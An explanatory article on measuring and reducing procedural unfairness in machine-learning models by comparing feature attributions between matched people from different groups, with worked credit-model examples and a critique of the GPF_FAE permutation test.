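# Reducing procedural unfairness in machine learning by acting on the features that explanations flag

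## Fair procedures, fair outcomes and feature attributions

Banks, courts and employers use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, bail or a job interview. Most research on the fairness of these models compares their decisions across groups, for example by checking whether a model approves women as often as men. Procedural fairness concerns how a model reaches those decisions. A model is procedurally fair when it applies similar logic to similar people from different groups.

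Some methods are meant to reduce procedural unfairness one feature at a time. A feature is an input to the model, such as income or age. These methods measure how much each feature contributed to each decision, look for features whose contributions differ between groups, and change the model or its data to reduce the difference.

### One decision, two sets of reasons

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, describe two loan applicants from different demographic groups with nearly identical finances. The model approves both, but the first approval depends mainly on credit score and income, and the second on employment history and collateral. Checking only the approval rates would not reveal this difference.

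Popoola and Sheppard classify such cases by pairing each person with a comparable person from the other group and checking separately whether the prediction and the reasoning behind it stay the same. The loan example falls in their Regime B, where the prediction is the same but the reasoning differs. They argue that a US lender who behaved this way would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act even if approval rates were balanced. This is their interpretation of the statute, but the moral intuition behind it, that like cases deserve like treatment, is old.

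A difference in reasoning can matter even when both applicants get the money. In their survey of the field, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine a model that penalizes one group more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Members of the two groups then face different incentives, whatever happened to these two applicants. A more practical worry is that two different lines of reasoning may agree about this pair and disagree about the next one.

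### What psychologists meant by a fair procedure

The distinction between fair results and fair processes comes from social psychology. Bobocel and Gosse, in *Procedural Justice*, trace its systematic study to the early 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated legal disputes. They separated control over the process (who presents the evidence) from control over the outcome (who decides the verdict). Disputants thought procedures were fairer when they could present their own evidence, and so preferred them, even when a third party had full control of the verdict. Later researchers repeatedly found that people who have had a say accept even unwelcome outcomes more readily.

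In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, who studied how people allocate rewards, proposed six rules for a fair procedure. It should treat people consistently, suppress bias, use accurate information, allow mistakes to be corrected, represent the concerns of the people it affects, and match their ethical standards. The list was largely speculation at the time, but Bobocel and Gosse report that later studies supported it.

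Machine learning researchers have mostly taken up the first rule, consistency. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* gives some support for this choice. It reviews four studies of Leventhal's criteria, and consistency was the main criterion in all four. One of the studies separated consistency over time from consistency across people and found that the second mattered more. But Tyler also interviewed 652 Chicago residents about their recent dealings with the police or the courts, and seven things independently shaped whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly. These included honesty, the chance to be heard and the chance to get errors corrected, but not consistency. So "procedural fairness" in machine learning is a narrower idea than its name suggests. A lender whose model weighs debt the same way for everyone meets the machine learning standard, but it doesn't meet Leventhal's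 if applicants have no chance to correct a wrong debt figure.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the narrow idea a formal statement. Take a person $x^{(i)}$ from one group and a person $x^{(j)}$ from the other, and let $\Phi(x)$ be some representation of how the model decided about $x$. Group procedural fairness requires

$$d_\Phi\big(\Phi(x^{(i)}),\Phi(x^{(j)})\big)\approx 0 \quad\text{whenever}\quad d_x\big(x^{(i)},x^{(j)}\big)\approx 0,$$

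where $d_x$ measures the distance between two people and $d_\Phi$ the distance between two decision processes. The definition is empty until someone decides what makes two people similar and what $\Phi$ is. Wang and colleagues use feature attributions for $\Phi$. (An earlier definition, which they reject, rests on whether people consider the input features themselves fair to use.)

A fair process does not guarantee fair outcomes either. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model whose logic is free of bias can still discriminate, because the bias may lie in the training data or in how people use the model.

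### Protected attributes and proxies

The protected attribute, which some papers call the sensitive attribute, is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. It is usually one of those listed in anti-discrimination law. A proxy is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it. The standard example is the zip code, which is closely related to race in segregated American cities. Ferrer and colleagues give the example of weightlifting ability, which correlates strongly with gender.

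Deleting the protected attribute from the data is not enough to prevent unfairness, because proxies for it remain. Deleting every feature that correlates with it might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data, as Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) warn in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*. For example, income may well differ between men and women, but it is also essential information for a lender.

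Popoola and Sheppard propose criteria for deciding which features count as legitimate financial features in credit decisions. A feature qualifies if it reflects the ability to repay, lending law permits its use, and it is not a *strong* proxy. Income, credit score and length of credit history typically qualify, while home address, educational institution and certain occupations typically do not. They leave it to domain experts and regulators to decide how strong a proxy is too strong.

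### Measuring unfair outcomes

Outcome fairness, which some papers call distributive fairness, has standard measures, and the methods in this field report them alongside their procedural results. Write $\hat y=1$ for a positive prediction, $y$ for the true label, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference in the rates of positive predictions:

$$DP=\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=s_1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=s_2)\big|.$$

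The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people whose true label is positive, for instance those who did repay:

$$EO=\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=s_1,y=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=s_2,y=1)\big|.$$

This is the gap in true-positive rates. The equalized odds gap brings in the false-positive rates too, that is, the rates of positive predictions among people whose true label is negative. With $\Delta_{TPR}$ and $\Delta_{FPR}$ for the two absolute differences, Wang and colleagues use the average:

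$$EOD=\tfrac12\big(\Delta_{TPR}+\Delta_{FPR}\big).$$

Le Quy and colleagues omit the factor of one half and use the sum, as do Popoola and Sheppard (2026) in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*. This difference is easy to overlook, and it can change whether a model counts as fair. Suppose two groups have true-positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70 and false-positive rates of 0.20 and 0.15. The averaged gap is 0.075 and the summed gap is 0.15. Wang and colleagues treat a model as fair in its outcomes when the gap is below 0.10, so this model would pass with the average and fail with the sum.

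The measures can also conflict. If 80 percent of one group repay their loans and 60 percent of the other, a model that predicts every case correctly has an equalized odds gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 0.20. All three formulas use only predictions, true labels and group membership, so they cannot distinguish between the two loan approvals above.

### Attributing a prediction to its features

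A feature attribution is a score for how much an input feature pushed one prediction up or down. The most common method in this field is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

Imagine that we learn an applicant's features one at a time. Before we know any of them, our best guess at the prediction is the average prediction. Each new feature moves the guess, and once we know them all we have arrived at the actual prediction. How far a given feature moves the guess can depend on what we already knew, so the Shapley value averages its effect over every possible order:

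$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big).$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features whose values we already know, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only those values. The difference at the end is how much the expected prediction changes when we also learn feature $j$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The attributions add up to the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so software usually approximates the sum.

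### A linear model by hand

For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, the sum collapses. The attribution of feature $j$ is its weight times its distance from the average:

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\bar x_j).$$

Take an invented credit model,

$$\text{score}=49+0.5\times\text{income}-1\times\text{debt}+10\times\text{area},$$

with income in thousands of dollars, debt as a percentage of income, and area equal to 1 for the north side of town and 0 for the south. The average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 30 and an area value of 0.6 (60 percent live in the north), so the average score is 50. The lender approves anyone who scores 52 or more. Applicants A and B have the same income and the same debt and live on different sides of town.

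| Feature | Weight | Average | A's value | A's attribution | B's value | B's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | +5 | 60 | +5 |
| Debt | −1 | 30 | 25 | +5 | 25 | +5 |
| Area | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | | | | +14 (score 64) | | +4 (score 54) |

The full formula gives the same numbers. If we learn A's area first, the expected score rises from 50 to 54. If we already know only the income or only the debt, it rises from 55 to 59. If we already know both, it rises from 60 to 64. The weights on these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, but they make no difference because the score rises by 4 in every case.

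The lender approves both applicants, but their attributions differ. Area helped A and hurt B, and if area is a proxy for race, this is the kind of difference the methods are meant to detect. The difference could also easily make the outcomes unequal. If both applicants' debt rose to 28 percent, A would score 61 and get the loan, while B would score 51 and be refused.

If B had earned less than A, B's income attribution would also have been lower, and that would not be unfair. The methods therefore compare matched pairs, which are similar people from different groups. A linear model applies the same weights to everybody, so attributions can differ only where feature values differ. A model can rely on credit score for one group and employment history for another, as in the opening example, only if it learns interactions between features, as neural networks and tree ensembles readily do.

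The independence assumption can change which features get credit. Suppose the weight on area were zero, but people in the north earned more. Learning that someone lives in the north would still raise our expectation of their income, and therefore of their score. If $v(S)$ is a true conditional expectation, area gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. If the software fills in the unknown features from the whole population, as if they were independent, area gets none. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features really are independent, and a proxy is by definition not independent of the protected attribute.

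### Gradient methods and the choice of baseline

The gradient of a model's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value. According to *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), this product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The paper adds that the estimate is misleading where the output has gone flat, because the gradient there is zero no matter how much the feature contributed to the output reaching that level.

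Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input:

$$IG_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients produces attributions that sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. For example, a one-feature function might rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stay flat afterwards. At $x=2$, gradient times input gives an attribution of 0, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1. Both methods take little compute. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

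For the linear credit model, integrated gradients with the average applicant as the baseline reproduces the attributions in the table. So does gradient times input, once we rescale every feature to have an average of zero. For nonlinear models, the methods can give different attributions. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Such disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

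Comparisons of attributions between groups depend on the choice of baseline. Popoola and Sheppard compare an applicant who earns 60,000 dollars, from a group with an average of 50,000, with a matched applicant who earns 62,000, from a group with an average of 55,000. Measured against their own groups' averages, the first applicant's income attribution is proportional to 10 and the second's to 7, although the model gives income the same weight for both. When both are measured against the first group's average, the figures are 10 and 12, which reflects the real difference in income. A poorly chosen baseline can therefore create the kind of gap that these methods treat as evidence of unfairness.

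### The approach in three steps, and its usual data

Wang and colleagues use the simplest form of the approach. First they explain the model's predictions for matched pairs and compare the two groups' attributions, which yields an overall score, GPF_FAE, between 0 (unfair) and 1 (fair). Next they flag the features whose attributions differ significantly between the groups, and then they intervene on those features. Interventions used in the field include removing a feature and retraining the model, penalizing the model during training for relying on the feature, and altering the feature's values in the data. A statistically significant difference in attributions does not by itself establish that a feature is unfair.

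Four datasets recur in the experiments. The last column gives the demographic parity gap that Wang and colleagues measured in each dataset's labels, rather than in a model's predictions.

| Dataset | People | Prediction task | Groups they compare | Gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 respondents to a 1994 US census survey | Income above 50,000 dollars | Women and men | 0.195 |
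| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | New offense within two years | African-American defendants and others | 0.132 |
| German credit | 1,000 borrowers at a German bank, 1973–1975 | Punctual repayment | Women and men | 0.075 |
| LSAT (Law School) | 20,798 US law students, 1991 | Passing the bar exam | Non-white and white students | 0.198 |

On COMPAS a positive prediction is bad news for the person, so the signs read the other way round.

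*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of fairness research up to mid-2021, counts 118 articles that used Adult, 81 that used COMPAS and 35 that used German credit, and finds serious faults in all three datasets. The income threshold in Adult is arbitrary, and measured fairness is very sensitive to it. The COMPAS labels record new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. In German credit, a single code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from it. Many papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues, still compare "women" with "men" on German credit.

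## How comparing explanations between groups flags a feature

Both GPF_FAE and the list of flagged features depend on which people Wang and colleagues pair up, so their method begins with the matching.

### Finding the pairs

Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and draw their pairs from it. They pick 50 people at random from one group and match each with the most similar person in the other group. They then do the same starting from the other group, so that the resulting 100 pairs represent both groups. If they started only from the women in the Adult dataset, for instance, they would rarely pick men who don't resemble any of the women in the data.

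Similarity here means a small Euclidean distance,

$$d_x(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-b_j)^2},$$

after rescaling every feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without the rescaling, a feature with large numbers, such as income in dollars, would drown out the rest. It makes no difference whether the sum includes the protected attribute. Everyone in the other group differs from the person in question by the same amount on it, so it cannot change who is nearest.

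Two details of the procedure affect how good the matches are. Wang and colleagues turn categories into whole numbers, so someone with occupation code 2 counts as closer to someone with code 3 than to someone with code 12, although the numbering is arbitrary. The algorithm also uses the nearest person as a match, however far away, and can use the same person more than once.

### From explanations to a p-value

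SHAP then explains the model's prediction for each person in the pairs. With 14 features, each person's explanation consists of 14 attributions, so each group is represented by 100 points in a 14-dimensional space. If the model uses the features in the same way for similar people, the two sets of points should have similar distributions.

Wang and colleagues measure the distance between the clouds with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. Theirs is exponential, so the similarity is 1 for identical points and falls quickly towards 0 as they move apart. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula in terms of average similarities:

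$$MMD^2=\bar k_{11}+\bar k_{22}-2\,\bar k_{12}.$$

Here $\bar k_{11}$ and $\bar k_{22}$ are the average similarities within each group, and $\bar k_{12}$ is the average similarity between members of different groups. If the two clouds coincide, people are as similar to the other group as to their own, and the result is close to zero.

In the invented credit model, living in the north earned every applicant an area attribution of +4, and living in the south earned −6. Suppose similarity is $e^{-\text{distance}}$. Any two northerners have a similarity of 1, and so do any two southerners, while a northerner and a southerner have a similarity of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The squared MMD is then almost exactly 2, the largest value it can take. (Software normally rescales the distances first, often by the median distance between all the points.)

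The MMD can detect differences that a simpler comparison of the two groups' average attributions would miss. If debt helped half of one group by 5 points, hurt the other half by 5, and made no difference to anyone in the other group, both averages would be zero but the MMD would not. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of the MMD as the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function from a class set by the kernel can produce, which explains the name.

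An MMD means little without a standard of comparison, because two random samples from the same population also differ a little. The standard here comes from a permutation test. The software pools the 200 lists of attributions, shuffles the group labels and computes the MMD again, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that separate the groups at least as much as the real labels do. With $B$ shuffles, the usual estimate, as in *A two-sample test for symmetric positive definite matrix distributions* (2026), counts the real labeling as one more shuffle:

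$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles with MMD}\ge\text{the observed MMD}\}}{B+1}.$$

This p-value is GPF_FAE. Wang and colleagues call a model procedurally unfair when GPF_FAE is 0.05 or less, and procedurally fair otherwise. Popoola and Sheppard's survey defines GPF_FAE as the MMD and mentions the p-value separately. That reverses the scale, because a fair model has an MMD near 0 and a p-value near 1.

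### Scores on models built to be fair or unfair

No collection of models with known procedural fairness existed, so Wang and colleagues built one. They used nine datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, LSAT, Dutch and KDD (both census data), Bank (from a marketing campaign), Default (on credit card debts), and a synthetic dataset. Because the last is synthetic, the researchers know exactly how its labels were generated.

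The synthetic dataset has 10,000 people. The protected attribute $x_s$ is 1 for 6,000 of them, the advantaged group, and 0 for the other 4,000. Two ordinary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, follow a standard normal distribution and have nothing to do with the group. The proxy $x_p$ follows a normal distribution centered on $x_s$ with a spread parameter of 0.1, so it nearly gives the group away. A person's label is positive when

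$$t=-0.2+1.5\,x_1+0.5\,x_2+0.5\,x_s+0.5\,x_p+\varepsilon$$

is at least zero, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Membership of the advantaged group adds 1 to $t$ on average, half of it directly and half through the proxy. By the formula, about 67 percent of the advantaged group and 46 percent of the other group should have positive labels. The gap that Wang and colleagues measured was 0.199.

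For the fair models, they trained small neural networks only on features weakly correlated with the protected attribute. These were $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the synthetic data, and features with a correlation below 0.10 in the real data. The threshold was 0.20 for COMPAS and LSAT, where every feature correlates fairly strongly with race. They assumed that models trained this way were fair, which isn't guaranteed because several weakly correlated features can together reveal a person's group.

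They built the unfair models using all the features and checked that the protected attribute pushed the two groups' predictions in opposite directions. On the four datasets whose labels were nearly balanced between the groups, they first resampled positive cases from the advantaged group until the gap in the labels exceeded 0.10. On COMPAS and LSAT, ordinary training didn't produce a clearly unfair model, so they added a small reward for a larger demographic parity gap.

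The table gives the results over ten runs. The last column shows how many features the one-at-a-time test flagged in the unfair models.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Score of fair model | Score of unfair model | Features flagged, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 0.943 | 0.012 | 2.80 |
| Dutch | 11 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.10 |
| LSAT | 11 | 0.990 | 0.001 | 1.50 |
| COMPAS | 7 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.40 |
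| German credit | 20 | 0.525 | 0.000 | 3.10 |
| KDD | 36 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 5.50 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.994 | 0.001 | 1.40 |
| Default | 23 | 0.993 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic | 4 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.00 |

The score separates the two kinds of model on every dataset. It does not measure outcomes, so the fair COMPAS model scores 1.000 despite a demographic parity gap of 0.182.

But low scores were to be expected for the unfair models, because Wang and colleagues chose them by their SHAP attributions, and the score also compares SHAP attributions. The models they trained in the ordinary way on COMPAS and LSAT are more informative. Both used race as an input, and their demographic parity gaps were 0.239 and 0.201. They scored 0.619 and 0.422, which makes them procedurally fair by the 0.05 rule. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can use a protected attribute without reasoning unfairly.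 Still, these scores are well below those of the models trained without race, so the explanations probably did differ in some way between groups.

### Turning up the weight on the protected attribute

To test whether the score also reflects the degree of unfairness, Wang and colleagues used logistic regression, a model with one weight per feature. They gave it the fair features plus the protected attribute, and set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. On each dataset they tried 50 evenly spaced weights, from zero up to a maximum that ranged from 0.2 to 5 across datasets (0.4 on Adult). The score fell as the weight rose on every dataset.

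This is better evidence than the extreme cases because only the model's reliance on the protected attribute changes. But the fall is gradual, so a model can put some weight on sex or race and still pass. It fails only if the difference in one attribution is large compared with the spread of all the others.

Wang and colleagues used the same logistic regressions to compare SHAP with gradient times input and integrated gradients. The scores from the three methods correlated almost perfectly on every dataset, and they conclude that the score does not depend on the choice of method. The experiment gives little support for that conclusion. Logistic regression on standardized features is linear until its last step, which turns a sum into a probability, and the three methods agree on such linear models, as they did on the credit model. The high correlations therefore follow largely from the choice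 of model. Neural networks, where the methods can diverge, would have been a harder test. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes the metric as dependent on the attribution method, which is the safer assumption for nonlinear models.

The gradient methods are much faster than SHAP. On one processor core, computing the score took an average of 84.71 seconds with SHAP, 0.24 seconds with gradient times input and 0.25 seconds with integrated gradients. SHAP's time ranged from 2.36 seconds on the synthetic data to 145.44 seconds on the Default dataset. However, SHAP works with any model, while the gradient methods need one whose gradients the software can compute.

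### Which features the test flagged

To find the source of a low score, Wang and colleagues keep the same pairs and attributions but look at one feature at a time. For example, they compute the MMD between the two groups' income attributions, 100 from each group, and run the permutation test. They flag the feature if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

In all ten runs on the synthetic data, the test flagged only the protected attribute and its proxy. On Default, it flagged only sex in every run. Default is also the only dataset where no other feature has a correlation of 0.10 or more with the protected attribute.

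On Adult it always flagged "sex" and "relationship". The values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife", so it is an obvious proxy for sex. In some runs it also flagged "hours-per-week" or "race", which brought the average to 2.80 features. The list was least stable on KDD, where it averaged 5.50 features with a standard deviation of 2.72. Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to real differences between the trained models, and argue that this is why detection should examine the model and not just the data. That is plausible, but each run also draws its pairs at random, and their experiment does not separate the two causes. Redrawing the pairs while keeping one model fixed would separate them.

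Once they had the list, they removed the flagged features or reduced their influence, and GPF_FAE rose.

### What a flag means

The results on "hours-per-week" raise a question about what the test detects, because working hours are a reasonable predictor of income and it is not obviously wrong for a model to use them.

For a linear model with independent features, the answer takes one line of algebra. Each attribution is the weight times the distance from the average, as Lundberg and Lee note, and for a matched pair $a$ and $b$ the average cancels:

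$$\phi_j(a)-\phi_j(b)=w_j(a_j-\bar x_j)-w_j(b_j-\bar x_j)=w_j\,(a_j-b_j).$$

Two matched people's attributions for a feature differ by the model's weight on that feature times the difference in the feature that remains after matching. If the model doesn't use the feature, their attributions are the same. They are also the same if the matching is perfect, however heavily the model relies on the feature and however closely the feature correlates with race or sex.

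In the earlier credit model, suppose the groups are north and south, and the northerners' nearest matches in the south earn 2,000 dollars less on average and have the same debts. With the model's weights of 0.5 for income, −1 for debt and 10 for area, the northerners' attributions are on average 1 point higher for income, 10 points higher for area and the same for debt. The model weighs income the same way for everyone, so the income attributions differ only because the matching was imperfect. With enough pairs, the test would still flag income.

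The formula explains the experimental results. People in different groups can't be matched on the protected attribute, so the test flags it whenever the model relies on it enough. A proxy as strong as $x_p$ is nearly as hard to match, because its values cluster around 1 in one group and around 0 in the other. In Adult, a husband can almost never be matched with a woman who has the same "relationship" value. A weaker proxy, such as a zip code with a mixed population, might match well and not be flagged. A legitimate feature whose typical values differ between the groups, like working hours, may match badly and be flagged. A flag therefore shows that the model relies on a feature and that the pairs still differ in it, but not whether the feature is a proxy or a legitimate predictor.

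Popoola and Sheppard make a related criticism. They note that comparing different people across groups may mix up legitimate group differences with procedural discrimination.

In a nonlinear model, attributions can also differ because the model treats the groups differently. Suppose it multiplies income by 0.5 for northerners and by 0.3 for southerners, with the same averages as before (an income of 50, and 60 percent of applicants in the north). SHAP gives a northerner with an income of 60 an income attribution of 4.6, and a southerner with the same income 3.6. Perfect matching would not remove this difference, which is the kind of double standard the method is meant to find. But the method would flag income as well as area, when the cause is how the model combines the two. Removing income in response would discard a useful predictor.

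### Why fair models score close to 1

Wang and colleagues do not discuss whether their p-values are calibrated. The argument in this subsection is an inference from their algorithm and published scores.

When there is no real difference and every other assumption of a test holds, all p-values are equally likely. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the chance of a p-value of 0.03 or less is then exactly 3 percent. The average p-value would be 0.5, and the mean of ten independent runs should fall between about 0.32 and 0.68 95 percent of the time. Yet eight of the nine fair models averaged at least 0.943, and four averaged 1.000.

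This is probably because the permutation test ignores the pairs. Shuffling the labels is valid when they are exchangeable, meaning that every assignment of labels is equally likely under the hypothesis of no difference. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) gives this as the condition under which a permutation test has the intended false-alarm rate at any sample size. Independent samples from one population meet this condition, but matched pairs do not, because the matching deliberately puts a near-copy of each person in the other group.

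In the extreme case, the two members of every pair have identical attributions. The two groups' attributions then match exactly, and the observed MMD is as low as possible. A random shuffle puts both members of some pairs in the same group, which makes the groups less alike. Every shuffle therefore gives an MMD at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is exactly 1.

Medical statisticians know a milder form of the problem. Austin (2011), in *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, simulated studies in which a treatment had no effect and treated patients were matched with similar untreated ones. A correct test at the 0.05 level should falsely detect an effect in 5 percent of such studies. A standard test that treats the two groups as independent did so in 2.1 to 5.1 percent, depending on the scenario, and the rate was below 4 percent in 14 of the 20 scenarios.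 A test designed for pairs stayed between 4.1 and 6.1 percent. The problem should be much more severe for attributions, because SHAP computes them from the same features used for matching, whereas matched patients can still have quite different outcomes.

A rough calculation with the credit model shows how much this reduces sensitivity. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, so income attributions have a standard deviation of 5 points. A 1-point difference between two independent groups of 100 people is then about 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant. If the income gaps within 100 pairs average 2,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars, the same 1-point difference is 10 standard errors in a paired comparison.

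A standard fix is to shuffle labels only within matched sets, as Zhu, Satten and colleagues (2021) recommend for matched samples of gut and other bacteria in *Constraining PERMANOVA and LDM to within-set comparisons by projection*. For each matched pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the two labels. But this test would detect every systematic difference that remained after matching, so it would probably flag more legitimate predictors as well as more proxies.

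The miscalibration makes the p-value usable as a rough scale of similarity. Because the shuffling ignores the pairs, fair models with good matches score reliably near 1, whereas a calibrated p-value for a fair model could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The 0.05 threshold doesn't have its usual meaning on this scale. The ordinary LSAT model's score of 0.42 would be unremarkable in a calibrated test, but it is low compared with the fair models' scores.

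### German credit and the problem of poor matches

The fair model on German credit scored only 0.525, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the matching. It is hard to find 100 pairs of similar borrowers in a test set of 200 people, and people who are not alike will get different explanations even from a fair model.

They checked this by searching for pairs in all 1,000 records. The average distance between partners fell from 2.772 to 2.331, and the score rose to 0.708. Even the improved matches are not close. Two people picked at random would be about 5.5 apart if the 15 standardized features were unrelated, so partners in the original pairs were about half as different as strangers. On the Dutch data, Wang and colleagues found that a fair model's score rose as more people were available for matching, up to about 1,200. They recommend searching among at least 1,000 people.

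The test's calibration may also explain these scores. When matched partners are barely more alike than random pairs, the two groups are close to independent samples, and the permutation test works roughly as it should. A fair model would then average about 0.5, as it did here. Better matches push the score towards 1 because they make the groups nearly identical. Under either explanation, the score depends on the quality of the matches as well as on the model, so comparing scores between datasets is risky. An auditor who reports GPF_FAE should also report the average distance between partners.

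For small datasets, Wang and colleagues propose generating artificial people to use as matches. They fit a kernel density estimate to the other group, which places a small probability distribution around each real person and adds these distributions together. From this estimate they draw between 100 and 2,000 artificial people and pick the one closest to the person who needs a match. On German credit, this made the scores of the hand-weighted logistic regressions behave more as they did on the other datasets. Drawing more candidates helped only slightly.

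Using artificial partners doesn't fix the problem with the score, because closer partners raise it whether or not they are realistic. An artificial borrower may combine a job, a loan and a housing situation that no real borrower has, and the model's explanation for such a person may not mean much. Wang and colleagues also warn that the generated data could introduce artifacts, and they prefer real matches whenever the dataset is large enough. On German credit, neither real nor artificial matches can make up for the data not recording borrowers' sex properly.

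### Many tests, and what a high score can show

Testing every feature separately raises the chance of a false flag. If the tests are calibrated and independent, and there are no real differences, a model with 14 features, as in Adult, has a 51 percent chance of at least one false flag at the 0.05 level. With 36 features, as in KDD, the chance is 84 percent, and the expected number of false flags is 1.8. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would give about 0.0036 for Adult. Wang and colleagues use 0.05 throughout but say that users may choose another threshold.

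In practice, ignoring the pairs seems to compensate for this. Default has 22 features besides sex, so ten runs involved 220 tests on them. If none of those features made any difference, calibrated tests should still have produced about 11 false flags, but these tests produced none. Relying on two errors to cancel out would be unwise, though, and anyone who repaired the permutation test would also need to correct for the number of features.

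A p-value is also a poor measure of how large a difference is. Greenland and colleagues stress that it depends on the size of the study, so a trivial difference can be significant in a large study and a large difference can go undetected in a small one. Wang and colleagues' experiments show this effect. When they computed the score with 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 pairs, the fair models' scores hardly changed, but the unfair models' scores fell as the number of pairs grew before levelling off. With too few pairs, a model built to be unfair could be judged fair. They chose 100 pairs as a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

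A score above 0.05 does not establish that a model is fair. The score is a p-value, and a large p-value means the data are not unusual under the hypothesis of no difference. The same data may fit many other hypotheses equally well. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat any score above 0.05 as meeting the requirement. In their follow-up, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) take scores closer to 1.0 to mean a fairer process.

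The size of the difference would be more informative. For each feature, an auditor could report the average gap in attributions within pairs, with a confidence interval, next to the average gap in the feature itself. In the credit example, the auditor would report an attribution gap of 1 point for income, from a remaining income difference of 2,000 dollars, and one of 10 points for area. A lender could then see that better matching would remove the income gap but only a change to the model would remove the area gap.

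## Other ways of deciding which features are unfair

When the explanation test flags a feature, the model relies on that feature and matched people still differ in it. The test does not show whether people would accept the feature as a reason, how much it adds to unequal outcomes, or whether it is a proxy for race or sex. Other methods address these questions directly, and they can flag quite different features.

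### Asking people which features are fair to use

In 2018, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed relying on people's moral judgments. They define a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its features fair to use. If $U$ is the set of people in the survey and $U_f$ the subset who accept feature $f$, a model with the feature set $F$ scores

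$$\frac{\big|\bigcap_{f\in F}U_f\big|}{|U|}.$$

This measure is demanding because it counts only people who accept every feature the model uses. If 90 percent of people accept each of five features, the model scores 0.9 when the same 10 percent object to all five, but 0.5 when a different 10 percent object to each.

For their survey, they recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers judged nine features for predicting reoffending in COMPAS and 30 features from New York police records for predicting whether a person stopped in the street had an illegal weapon. Each feature got 200 judgments. For each feature, workers said whether it was fair to use, whether it would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made false predictions of high risk more common in one group than in another. The researchers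 deliberately left "fair" undefined.

On COMPAS, workers rated the current charge and the number of prior offenses as the fairest features to use, followed by the juvenile record, with age, sex and race last. Acceptance rose when a feature improved accuracy and fell considerably when it increased disparity, but the ranking stayed much the same. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that such judgments draw on background knowledge missing from the data: whether the feature reflects a voluntary choice, how reliably it can be measured, whether its use invades privacy, and whether it is causally relevant. Very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and reacted less strongly to disparity.

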